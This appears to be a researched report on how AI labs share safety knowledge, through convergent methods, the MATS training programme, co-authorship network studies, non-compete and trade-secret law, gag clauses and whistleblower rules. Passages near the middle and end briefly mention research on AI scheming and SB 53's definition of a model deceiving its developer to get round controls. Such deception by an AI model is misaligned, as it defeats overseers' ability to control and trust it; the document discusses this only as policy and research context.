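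Another commenter argues that the open models are worse than they seem because their developers concentrate on coding and computer use, where the models look strong, and do less to keep test questions out of the training data. The commenter admits that part of this argument rests on research three or four years old. Shlegeris himself acknowledges that copying from private models' outputs makes open developers' algorithms look better than they are. So the small performance gap is fairly weak evidence that labs have few secrets.

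The dispute is hard to settle because outsiders don't know about the secrets that labs have managed to keep. Every example Shlegeris gives eventually became public. If three labs now share a method that no outsider has heard of, it can't appear on his list, and he would probably underestimate how much the labs have in common. Lab employees could partly correct this, but someone who knows a rival's secret has good reason not to say so. The commenter gives no examples.

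Private information may also be worth less than it seems to people without access to it. One reply points out that researchers learn less from reading about a lab's experiments than from running their own, which fits earlier research on tacit knowledge. Another suggests that secrets can mislead the people who hold them, because employees who are sure their lab has the best approach to a problem may ignore good work done elsewhere.

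### Why labs end up with the same methods

Labs often adopt similar methods within months of one another, and it is tempting to treat this as evidence that their researchers talk. But they might well do so anyway. Suppose that two labs whose researchers share secrets will arrive at the same method within a year 90% of the time, and that two labs whose researchers never talk will do so 75% of the time. Someone who initially thought that sharing and silence were equally likely, and then saw two labs converge, should raise the probability of sharing only from 50% to about 55%:

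0.90 / (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.55.

These figures are invented, but there are several reasons to think that labs would often converge without private talk.

Reasoning models are the best-documented case. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, says OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years before it spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in just a few months. This happened after OpenAI released o1. If private conversations had been enough for rivals to build comparable models, they would probably have done so sooner. They may have heard rumours and decided the idea wasn't worth the computing power until they could see how well it worked.

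Once one lab shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into it, an effect that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the four-minute mile. Other labs can also use the product to work out how it was made. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Open models make copying even easier. DeepSeek published a paper on its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download the model, so later developers could learn about reasoning models without knowing someone at OpenAI.

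A lab can also copy an ability without learning the method behind it, so similar test scores don't show that two labs know the same things. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs. Epoch AI reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on R1's answers scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. On a set of hard science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%.

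Computing power is another common cause. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For a model with score y on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they estimated that

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(computing power) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

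All else equal, a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the computing power. The period effect measures progress that developers share, and the developer effect measures what one company consistently does better than others, through secret methods, better data or good engineering.

For the best models, computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times more computing power over the period, but the computing power used for the top models grew about 5,000-fold. Labs with similar budgets would therefore tend to get similar results even if they kept every secret. But among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, so much of what makes a company efficient evidently doesn't spread quickly. Mertens and colleagues can't tell how much of the shared progress came from gossip, because their estimate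 combines gossip with published papers and independent discovery. Their data end just as reasoning models were spreading.

Researchers at different labs are likely to make the same discoveries independently because they start from much the same knowledge. They read the same papers, and many come from the same few doctoral programmes. In safety research, for example, Anthropic and an outside group published papers on sparse autoencoders at nearly the same time.

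Private talk and hiring should matter most for methods that outsiders can't work out from a finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast reasoning models, which are easy to notice and imitate, with subtle training tricks that leave no obvious sign. Much of the safety practice Shlegeris wants to know about probably leaves no obvious sign either. Finding that two labs use the same unusual recipe for character training would be much better evidence of sharing than the spread of reasoning models, but outsiders can't compare the recipes while both are secret.

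## Fieldwork and co-authorship studies of the safety community

Social scientists can study where safety researchers at rival labs meet, who trains and funds them, and who writes papers with whom. This work explains fairly well how these researchers come to know and trust one another. It gives much less idea of what they share with one another, because social scientists can't listen to their private conversations.

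### An epistemic community

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI form an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

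The study describes four activities that keep the community going. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work, lists the same four:

- online forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and steer them towards jobs
- forecasting, such as estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the organisers choose.

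Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a tech company and reads safety papers from the community's forums in the evenings. Two people with this history could work for rival labs and still have read the same books, taken advice from the same people and learned the same standards for a good argument.

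Ahmed explains the study's origins in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a close-knit group at AI events, and wanted to see what would happen when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began to fund its causes in 2022. Some of the money paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and the professors thought of it as an ordinary grant. Bankman-Fried's company soon went bankrupt, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also met people who wore EA merchandise and said they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas, so membership can be as much about friends as about beliefs.

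The study aims to describe the community rather than measure it, so it can't show what share of safety staff at any lab belong to it. It also isn't neutral. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and one of the editors, Jenna Burrell, places herself roughly in the AI ethics community, which often competes with AI safety for attention and money. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers, so the review process was itself somewhat insular.

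### Where people from rival labs meet

Many safety researchers discuss their work on LessWrong, a public forum that grew out of the rationalist community, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment is not enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A researcher's standing there depends partly on people at other labs. But anyone can read the posts, so results on the forum reach competitors and the public at the same time.

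Offices and training programmes allow more private contact. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, advises several other organisations in the field, and decides on some grants for the funding platform Manifund. So one person can have a say in who gets training, office space and money.

MATS also runs talks and workshops with AI experts. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024 visited Google DeepMind's London offices, and that those in London gave one another short talks on Tuesdays. Contacts like these are an obvious way for early-career researchers to get to know lab staff before the researchers have any confidential information to share. Nobody seems to have studied what people discuss at these events.

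### MATS: who gets in and where they go

MATS is the best-documented of these institutions. Its mentors include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND, the AI Futures Project and the interpretability company Goodfire, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. Some fellows work with a whole research group, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and some stay for another six months or more. The lists of mentors' employers don't show how many mentors come from each lab.

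About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made offers to about 120 of them, or 5.5%. Applications had grown about twentyfold over three years, according to Transformer.

The selection process favours people who already do similar work. After a language model had screened out clearly unsuitable applicants, the track for experimental research gave each remaining applicant a score:

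score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

MATS then counted research skills in full if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, at 85% if it was adjacent, and at 60% if it was distant. Someone with 80 out of 100 on all three measures would score 80 with directly relevant experience but 64 with distant experience. About 600 people reached the last stage, in which mentors ranked the applicants to their own projects. Weighting skills by relevance is a sensible way to find people who can be useful within 12 weeks, but it also makes good researchers from other fields less likely to get in. Academics with relevant experience don't need ties to the safety community to get full credit.

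According to the newest MATS figures, 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The earlier figure was about 80%, but it covered a different group of alumni and was worded differently, so the share may not have fallen. *Apply to MATS 9.0* counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, RAND, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and other organisations combined. The announcement gives only a total, so we can't tell from it whether most of them work at one lab.

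The results of a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 are hard to trust. The unsigned analysis uses answers from 106 people who chose to respond, and its cohort figures together imply that about 81% of them worked at a frontier lab and about 95% at an AI safety organisation. Either most people count in both categories or there is an error in the coding. The answers about how the programme helped are more informative. Increased skill came first with 32 mentions, but 24 people named professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. At least for the alumni who answered, MATS was a source of contacts as well as training.

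Some MATS alumni use their training to make models more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that three alumni described their work as AI capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did both alignment and pretraining there. Though few, these cases show that a safety programme can supply a lab with staff for the work its competitors would most like to know about.

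### Friends, partners and funders

Transformer's article on insularity reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area almost always have close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. It adds that some researchers in EA and rationalist circles live with, date and spend time online with only one another. These are a journalist's impressions from interviews, not a count, but they agree with reports of rival researchers sharing group houses. The article is undated, but events it mentions suggest that it appeared in late 2025.

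Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this.) Donors close to effective altruism pay for MATS and for much of the academic work that trains alignment researchers.

The ties around METR, which tests the labs' models, are unusually close. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and whose wife advised Coefficient on AI. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

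Transformer's sources say people generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, and nothing in the article shows that a friendship or grant changed the result of an evaluation. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Ahmed told Hendrix about forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links to effective altruism, and contrasted this advice with the disclosures expected from scientists who take tobacco industry money.

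### The gap between safety and ethics

Co-authorship is easier to count than friendship. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used it to measure how far AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on existing harms such as bias and unfair treatment. From the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 6,442 papers with a list of keywords and a language model that checked the matches. Each paper then got a score:

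score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper from 0 (purely about ethics) to 1 (purely about safety), and scored each author the same way, based on all their papers in the collection. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564.

The main result is that homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group, was 83.1% overall. For links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics was 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others, but this follows from the way links count. The three percentages imply that out of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 cross between the fields. The overall figure is

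(469 + 362) / 1,000 = 83.1%,

while the figure for safety is

469 / (469 + 169) = 73.5%.

The 169 cross-field links count against both groups separately but only once in the total.

If people had picked co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would still have joined people on the same side. The observed share is far higher, partly because the labels and the links are based on the same papers. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. Every cross-field link must involve at least one person with keywords of both kinds. Such people make up 51% of the network, and the calculation seems to place each of them on one side or the other. Three colleagues who write two safety papers together, and nothing else in the collection, automatically get the same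 label. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem because shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers.

They also asked how much the connection between the fields depends on a few people. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. Bridge concentration is the share of all shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the best-connected authors.

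| Network | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Same links, shuffled labels | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired at random, same number per author | 38.3% | 77.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but these results are for 5% of authors. More importantly, the figure is almost as high when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific people are on most of the paths in this network no matter how it is divided, so the 88.1% is weak evidence that the bridge between safety and ethics in particular is fragile.

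The share of pairs who can reach one another at all is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap between the fields looks real on this measure but is not enormous.

None of this measures ties between labs, because a paper by two Anthropic colleagues would count as a link within safety just as a paper by one person from Anthropic and one from OpenAI would. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of their safety work. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. OpenAlex, a large research database, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website.

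*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include preprints. The study, released in March and since revised, covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. It looks at what the papers discuss, whereas Roytburg and Miller looked at who wrote them. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' ideas.

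By this test, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Another 72 papers acknowledged the other field while pursuing a separate agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two, and 32 were openly hostile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest mark for engagement if it never mentions the other field. A paper about a faster way to find circuits in a language model may have no reason to discuss racial bias in hiring, so the 95.4% figure mostly reflects how specialised research papers are.

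The two studies agree that the fields work largely apart, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less often than other researchers do. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave the study of relations between the communities to fieldwork like Ahmed's, and their results can't show whether safety researchers at different labs have close ties.

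### Who publishes with whom at the labs

The closest work to a co-authorship study broken down by lab is *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students. They collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and asked readers to help check the list.

In their network of individuals, every pair of authors on the same paper gets a link. Its weight is

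1 / √(n − 1),

where n is the number of authors, so two people who write a paper alone have a link of weight 1, while any two people on a 17-author paper have a link of weight 0.25. This keeps papers with very long author lists from swamping the rest. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network.

Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of the group had moved in mid-career, often between a university and a company, rather than as graduate students taking their first industry job. This fits the case histories well, because people who change employers bring their co-authors into contact with a new group.

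Publication counts probably explain some of this pattern, because someone with several papers in the collection has more chances both to appear under two employers and to link different groups of people. A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed and published the same number of papers.

For institutions, the students gave more weight to collaborations with several people on each side. If a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, the link between them grows by

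ln(1 + a × b).

A paper with five authors from each of two institutions adds about 3.3 to the strength of the link between them, while one with nine authors from one and one from the other adds about 2.3. The study then ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an institution with strong links to other well-connected institutions. Elite universities ranked highest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had produced the most papers in the study but ranked much lower, which suggests that their staff publish mostly with their own colleagues.

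Researchers at rival labs may still talk to each other even though they only occasionally write papers together. Co-authorship measures only the collaboration that employers have allowed to become public, so two friends who compare notes every week but never publish together have no link in the network. Labs may also be willing to let staff talk to outsiders but reluctant to share credit or go through another company's approval process.

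The choice of papers also affects the results. The students hand-picked papers to represent what practitioners see as the most important work, starting from landmark papers and checking reading lists such as LessWrong's best posts and a Harvard course syllabus. One commenter thought adding all the papers from MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Fellows on those programmes often work with mentors from other institutions and may give their university as their affiliation. This could make universities look more central than they are and hide some of the labs' outside ties. The students accepted both points and planned to test a larger collection.

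They describe AI safety as a "trading zone", in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a conference abstract that may come from the same project, uses the same term and finds that researchers with both academic and commercial credentials hold the network together. If so, people who have worked in more than one place link the labs more than joint projects do.

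### Does a close community breed groupthink?

People who train together, live near one another and depend on the same funders may also make the same mistakes. Suppose that three labs each have a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw in a popular safety method. If they judge independently, the chance that all three overlook it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If they all rely on an assumption their staff picked up from the same mentors, it could be as high as 20%. The figures are invented, but they show how job moves and friendships can do harm even when no secrets leak. The contacts that spread good methods also make it less likely that someone will notice a bad one.

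A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer applies this worry to research on scheming by AI systems, comparing the field with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1970s, several researchers believed that chimpanzees they had taught to sign were producing sentences. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the projects, later reviewed video recordings and concluded that his chimpanzee, Nim, was largely imitating his teachers. The people closest to the animals had wanted to see language and had read too much into striking examples.

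According to the 2025 paper, most claims of scheming come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that already expects AI to reach human level soon. These researchers may be inclined to see scheming where a model is only following a confusing instruction. The paper still takes the risk seriously and calls for more careful experiments. The warning is fair, but a close community of sceptics could just as easily explain away real evidence.

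Interpretability is another example. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the detailed mechanisms inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of funders associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods.

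Alignment research may have few outside checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as about 28%. The test is also hard to pass, since replications usually come after the original paper. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations properly.

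Defenders of the community argue that trust makes research faster. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone you already know than to vet a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then newer models are out. These are good reasons to circulate drafts among friends, but researchers could still seek an outside opinion later. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that one common excuse for not publishing in academic venues was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

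The field was also tiny for most of its history. For about a decade hardly anyone else took the problem seriously, so its few researchers were bound to know one another, as specialists in any small academic subject do. The field's small size explains these close ties well, but it is a weaker defence of them now that thousands of people apply to a single training programme.

One reader who commented on the Transformer article thought most of the critique was a few years out of date, because training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism and people in the field work on very different research agendas. Another wanted more nuance, saying that the UK institute has made a big push to involve traditional academics and that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference. The available figures don't quite support the claim about MATS, though they do show a lot of outside review for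 a community said to avoid it. In the spring 2024 extension cohort, 75% of fellows published something and 57% of those got a paper into a conference, or about 43% of the whole cohort.

Members also criticise one another in public, as Hendrycks and Krueger have done. Having many organisations doesn't guarantee independent views if the same people trained their staff and the same donors fund them, but close ties don't always prevent disagreement. Neel Nanda learned interpretability at Anthropic, yet his team at DeepMind publicly reported poor results from a method that Anthropic had made famous. Later in 2025, DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability.

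## Contracts, court rulings and publication rules

Employment contracts and local law govern how soon a safety researcher can start at another lab, what knowledge they can use there and whom they can warn about a danger. Each lab also decides which findings its staff may publish. The law differs greatly between California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and Britain, where DeepMind is based.

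### Non-competes in California and Britain

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The law makes exceptions for people who sell a business or leave a partnership, but not for employees who know valuable secrets. In 2008 the state's supreme court also rejected narrower restrictions, such as a temporary ban on serving former clients. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and join Anthropic immediately.

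Lawmakers strengthened the ban, effective January 2024. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that employees can now sue over a void non-compete, that the ban covers agreements signed outside the state, and that employers had to tell staff which clauses were void. The notice requirement matters because employees may otherwise obey a clause that no court would enforce.

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. The law sets no maximum length or minimum salary for non-competes, and employers don't have to pay people while the restriction lasts, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* (2026).

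In April 2025, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had six-month non-competes for some staff who worked on its Gemini models and year-long ones for some senior researchers. Some received their salary for the whole period. Google said that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. The report relied on former employees and covered AI staff in general, so it doesn't show how many safety researchers had to wait before joining a competitor.

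A year is a long time in AI. Suppose that what a researcher knows about current projects loses half its value every six months. The share left after m months is then

(1/2)^(m/6),

which is 50% after a six-month non-compete and 25% after a year. The half-life is invented, and good judgement about which experiments to try probably lasts much longer than news of current projects. For safety knowledge with little exclusive value, a long wait gains the old lab hardly anything and keeps a specialist out of the field for up to a year.

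British law has not changed since that report. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 9 October 2026 that the government would legislate so that non-competes no longer stop start-ups and growing firms from hiring. The autumn Budget confirmed the plan and extended it to the whole economy, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026) reports that the government will not set out a detailed position until early 2027. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government has not chosen between a ban, a time limit and a salary threshold, or decided whether a new law would affect existing contracts.

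Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, favours banning non-compete clauses below a certain salary and limiting their length above it. Senior AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so only the time limit would help them. In 2023, an earlier government proposed a three-month limit. With the half-life above, a researcher's current knowledge would keep about 71% of its value after a three-month wait.

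The reform is unlikely to change much soon. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) lists attempts at reform going back to 2016, none of which became law. It also reports that some employers responded to the 2023 proposal with longer notice periods and garden leave, in which a person who has resigned stays on the payroll but away from work. Six months of garden leave keeps a researcher from joining a rival for as long as a six-month non-compete would. The government also plans to consult on notice periods and garden leave.

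Moving to San Francisco might free a DeepMind researcher from a British non-compete, because California's ban now covers agreements signed elsewhere. But Google could still ask an English court to enforce the agreement, and it's unclear which court's ruling would prevail in practice.

### What a trade-secret claim must prove

A Californian lab that can't stop a researcher from joining a rival can still sue if the researcher takes its secrets there. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, the lab has to show that the information was a trade secret, and that the defendant acquired it improperly, or disclosed or used it without permission. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that the information was someone else's trade secret.

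Knowledge that an expensive approach fails can also be a trade secret, since it would save a competitor the cost of finding out. This is awkward for a researcher who watched a training run fail and later advises a new employer against a similar one. The old lab may formally own that knowledge, but it is very hard to separate from the researcher's general experience.

Courts in some other states will act if a person's new job is so similar to the old one that they could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this inevitable disclosure. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that California rejects the idea because it would bring back non-competes under another name. A company suing there needs evidence of what the defendant actually did.

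xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not have enough. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and xAI alleged that two of them took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. The case was about xAI's Grok models, not safety research. On 24 February 2026, the federal judge Rita Lin dismissed it because xAI had described eight departures without alleging any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin gave xAI a chance to try again.

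The new complaint focused on a presentation that one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he revealed how it had trained Grok 4. It argued that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets, but this required assuming that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", that OpenAI's engineers thought the word referred to xAI's information and not to the recruitment process, and that they realised the material was a trade secret and not just sensitive. Lin found an innocent alternative to each assumption.

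Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. Lin ruled that even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them passively, which is different from acquiring them, and that asking recruits about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Otherwise, Lin wrote, employers could face "liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

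The ruling ended the case in Lin's court, but xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. The same day, OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage its staff from leaving. The court refused on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that xAI's allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious". Another lab with a weak but honest claim can therefore still sue with little risk of having to pay the other side's legal fees.

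Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July, concerns hardware, but it includes allegations of actively collecting a competitor's material, which were missing from xAI's lawsuit. Apple alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used it to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. If true, this conduct goes well beyond listening to a presentation.

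OpenAI denies wrongdoing. At a hearing on 14 October, it agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, after the judge said he was "highly likely" to order this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. In November it countersued, alleging that Apple had taken OpenAI's secrets and used unfair employment agreements to keep engineers. OpenAI objects to terms including a one-year restriction on recruiting former colleagues, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026). The trial is due to start in July 2027, and neither company has proved its allegations.

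Under the xAI ruling, a safety researcher in California can still say a lot about past work in a job interview. But a candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets can still be personally liable, even if the hiring lab is not, and xAI had already sued Li separately. A cautious candidate would describe their skills and the problems they worked on, and leave out unpublished results.

Even a lab with a strong case may struggle to prove that a rival used its secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the xAI case ended before the court had to consider how to prove such use. A search of a rival's computers might turn up a copied source file, but a better way of choosing examples for alignment training could spread through one spoken sentence and leave nothing recognisable in the finished model. The absence of successful lawsuits over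 safety methods is therefore weak evidence that none have leaked.

### Exit agreements and the freedom to criticise

Confidentiality terms protect particular information. A non-disparagement clause goes further, because it bars criticism of a company even when the criticism reveals no secret.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's wealth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI but could not reveal all his reasons.

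OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such terms. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the clause was mutual, but not from their confidentiality obligations.

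Anthropic had used similar agreements, though apparently without threatening vested equity. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some departing staff had signed non-disparagement agreements, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Neel Nanda, by then at DeepMind, replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to mention that it existed, though Anthropic had since released him from it. So for some time, a lack of public complaints from former Anthropic staff was weaker evidence than it seemed that they had none.

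On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was in principle not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the non-criticism clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Dozens of British staff then discussed it on an internal messaging platform, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

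A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has also stopped applying it to new hires after they leave, but existing contracts still contain it. The assurance offers some protection, but a cautious person might still want the clause removed. One employee quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

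All three companies have had agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising them, and all three at least partly backed down after the agreements became public. A lab's reputation for openness is a poor guide to the wording of its contracts.

### Whistleblower protection

A month after the Vox report, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two, including Nanda, at DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the group was legal.

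The letter asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. The most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge the danger and that publication can't be undone.

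California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of this. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, they may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract or policy to prevent the report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

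Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. Evidence that a lab is about to release a model that gives such help would probably qualify, but a well-founded complaint that the lab's alignment research is careless might not.

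Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes among these incidents a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who monitors models for deception presumably qualifies. It's less clear whether an interpretability researcher does, and a pretraining engineer who happens to find the same evidence probably doesn't. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition ambiguous, but notes that all employees are protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* considers the definition far too narrow.

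Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employees need only a good-faith belief to report internally, a lower standard than for reporting to the authorities. But anonymity may offer little protection if only two people on a team of eight ran the experiment.

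The table shows roughly where this leaves a safety researcher who is leaving a Californian lab.

| Listener | What the researcher may disclose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| New employer | General skills and experience | No trade secrets or other confidential information |
| Managers at the old lab, before leaving | Any danger or violation | SB 53 protects reports only to people with authority over the researcher or the problem, or through the anonymous channel |
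| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Unclear how far SB 53 protects people who have already left |
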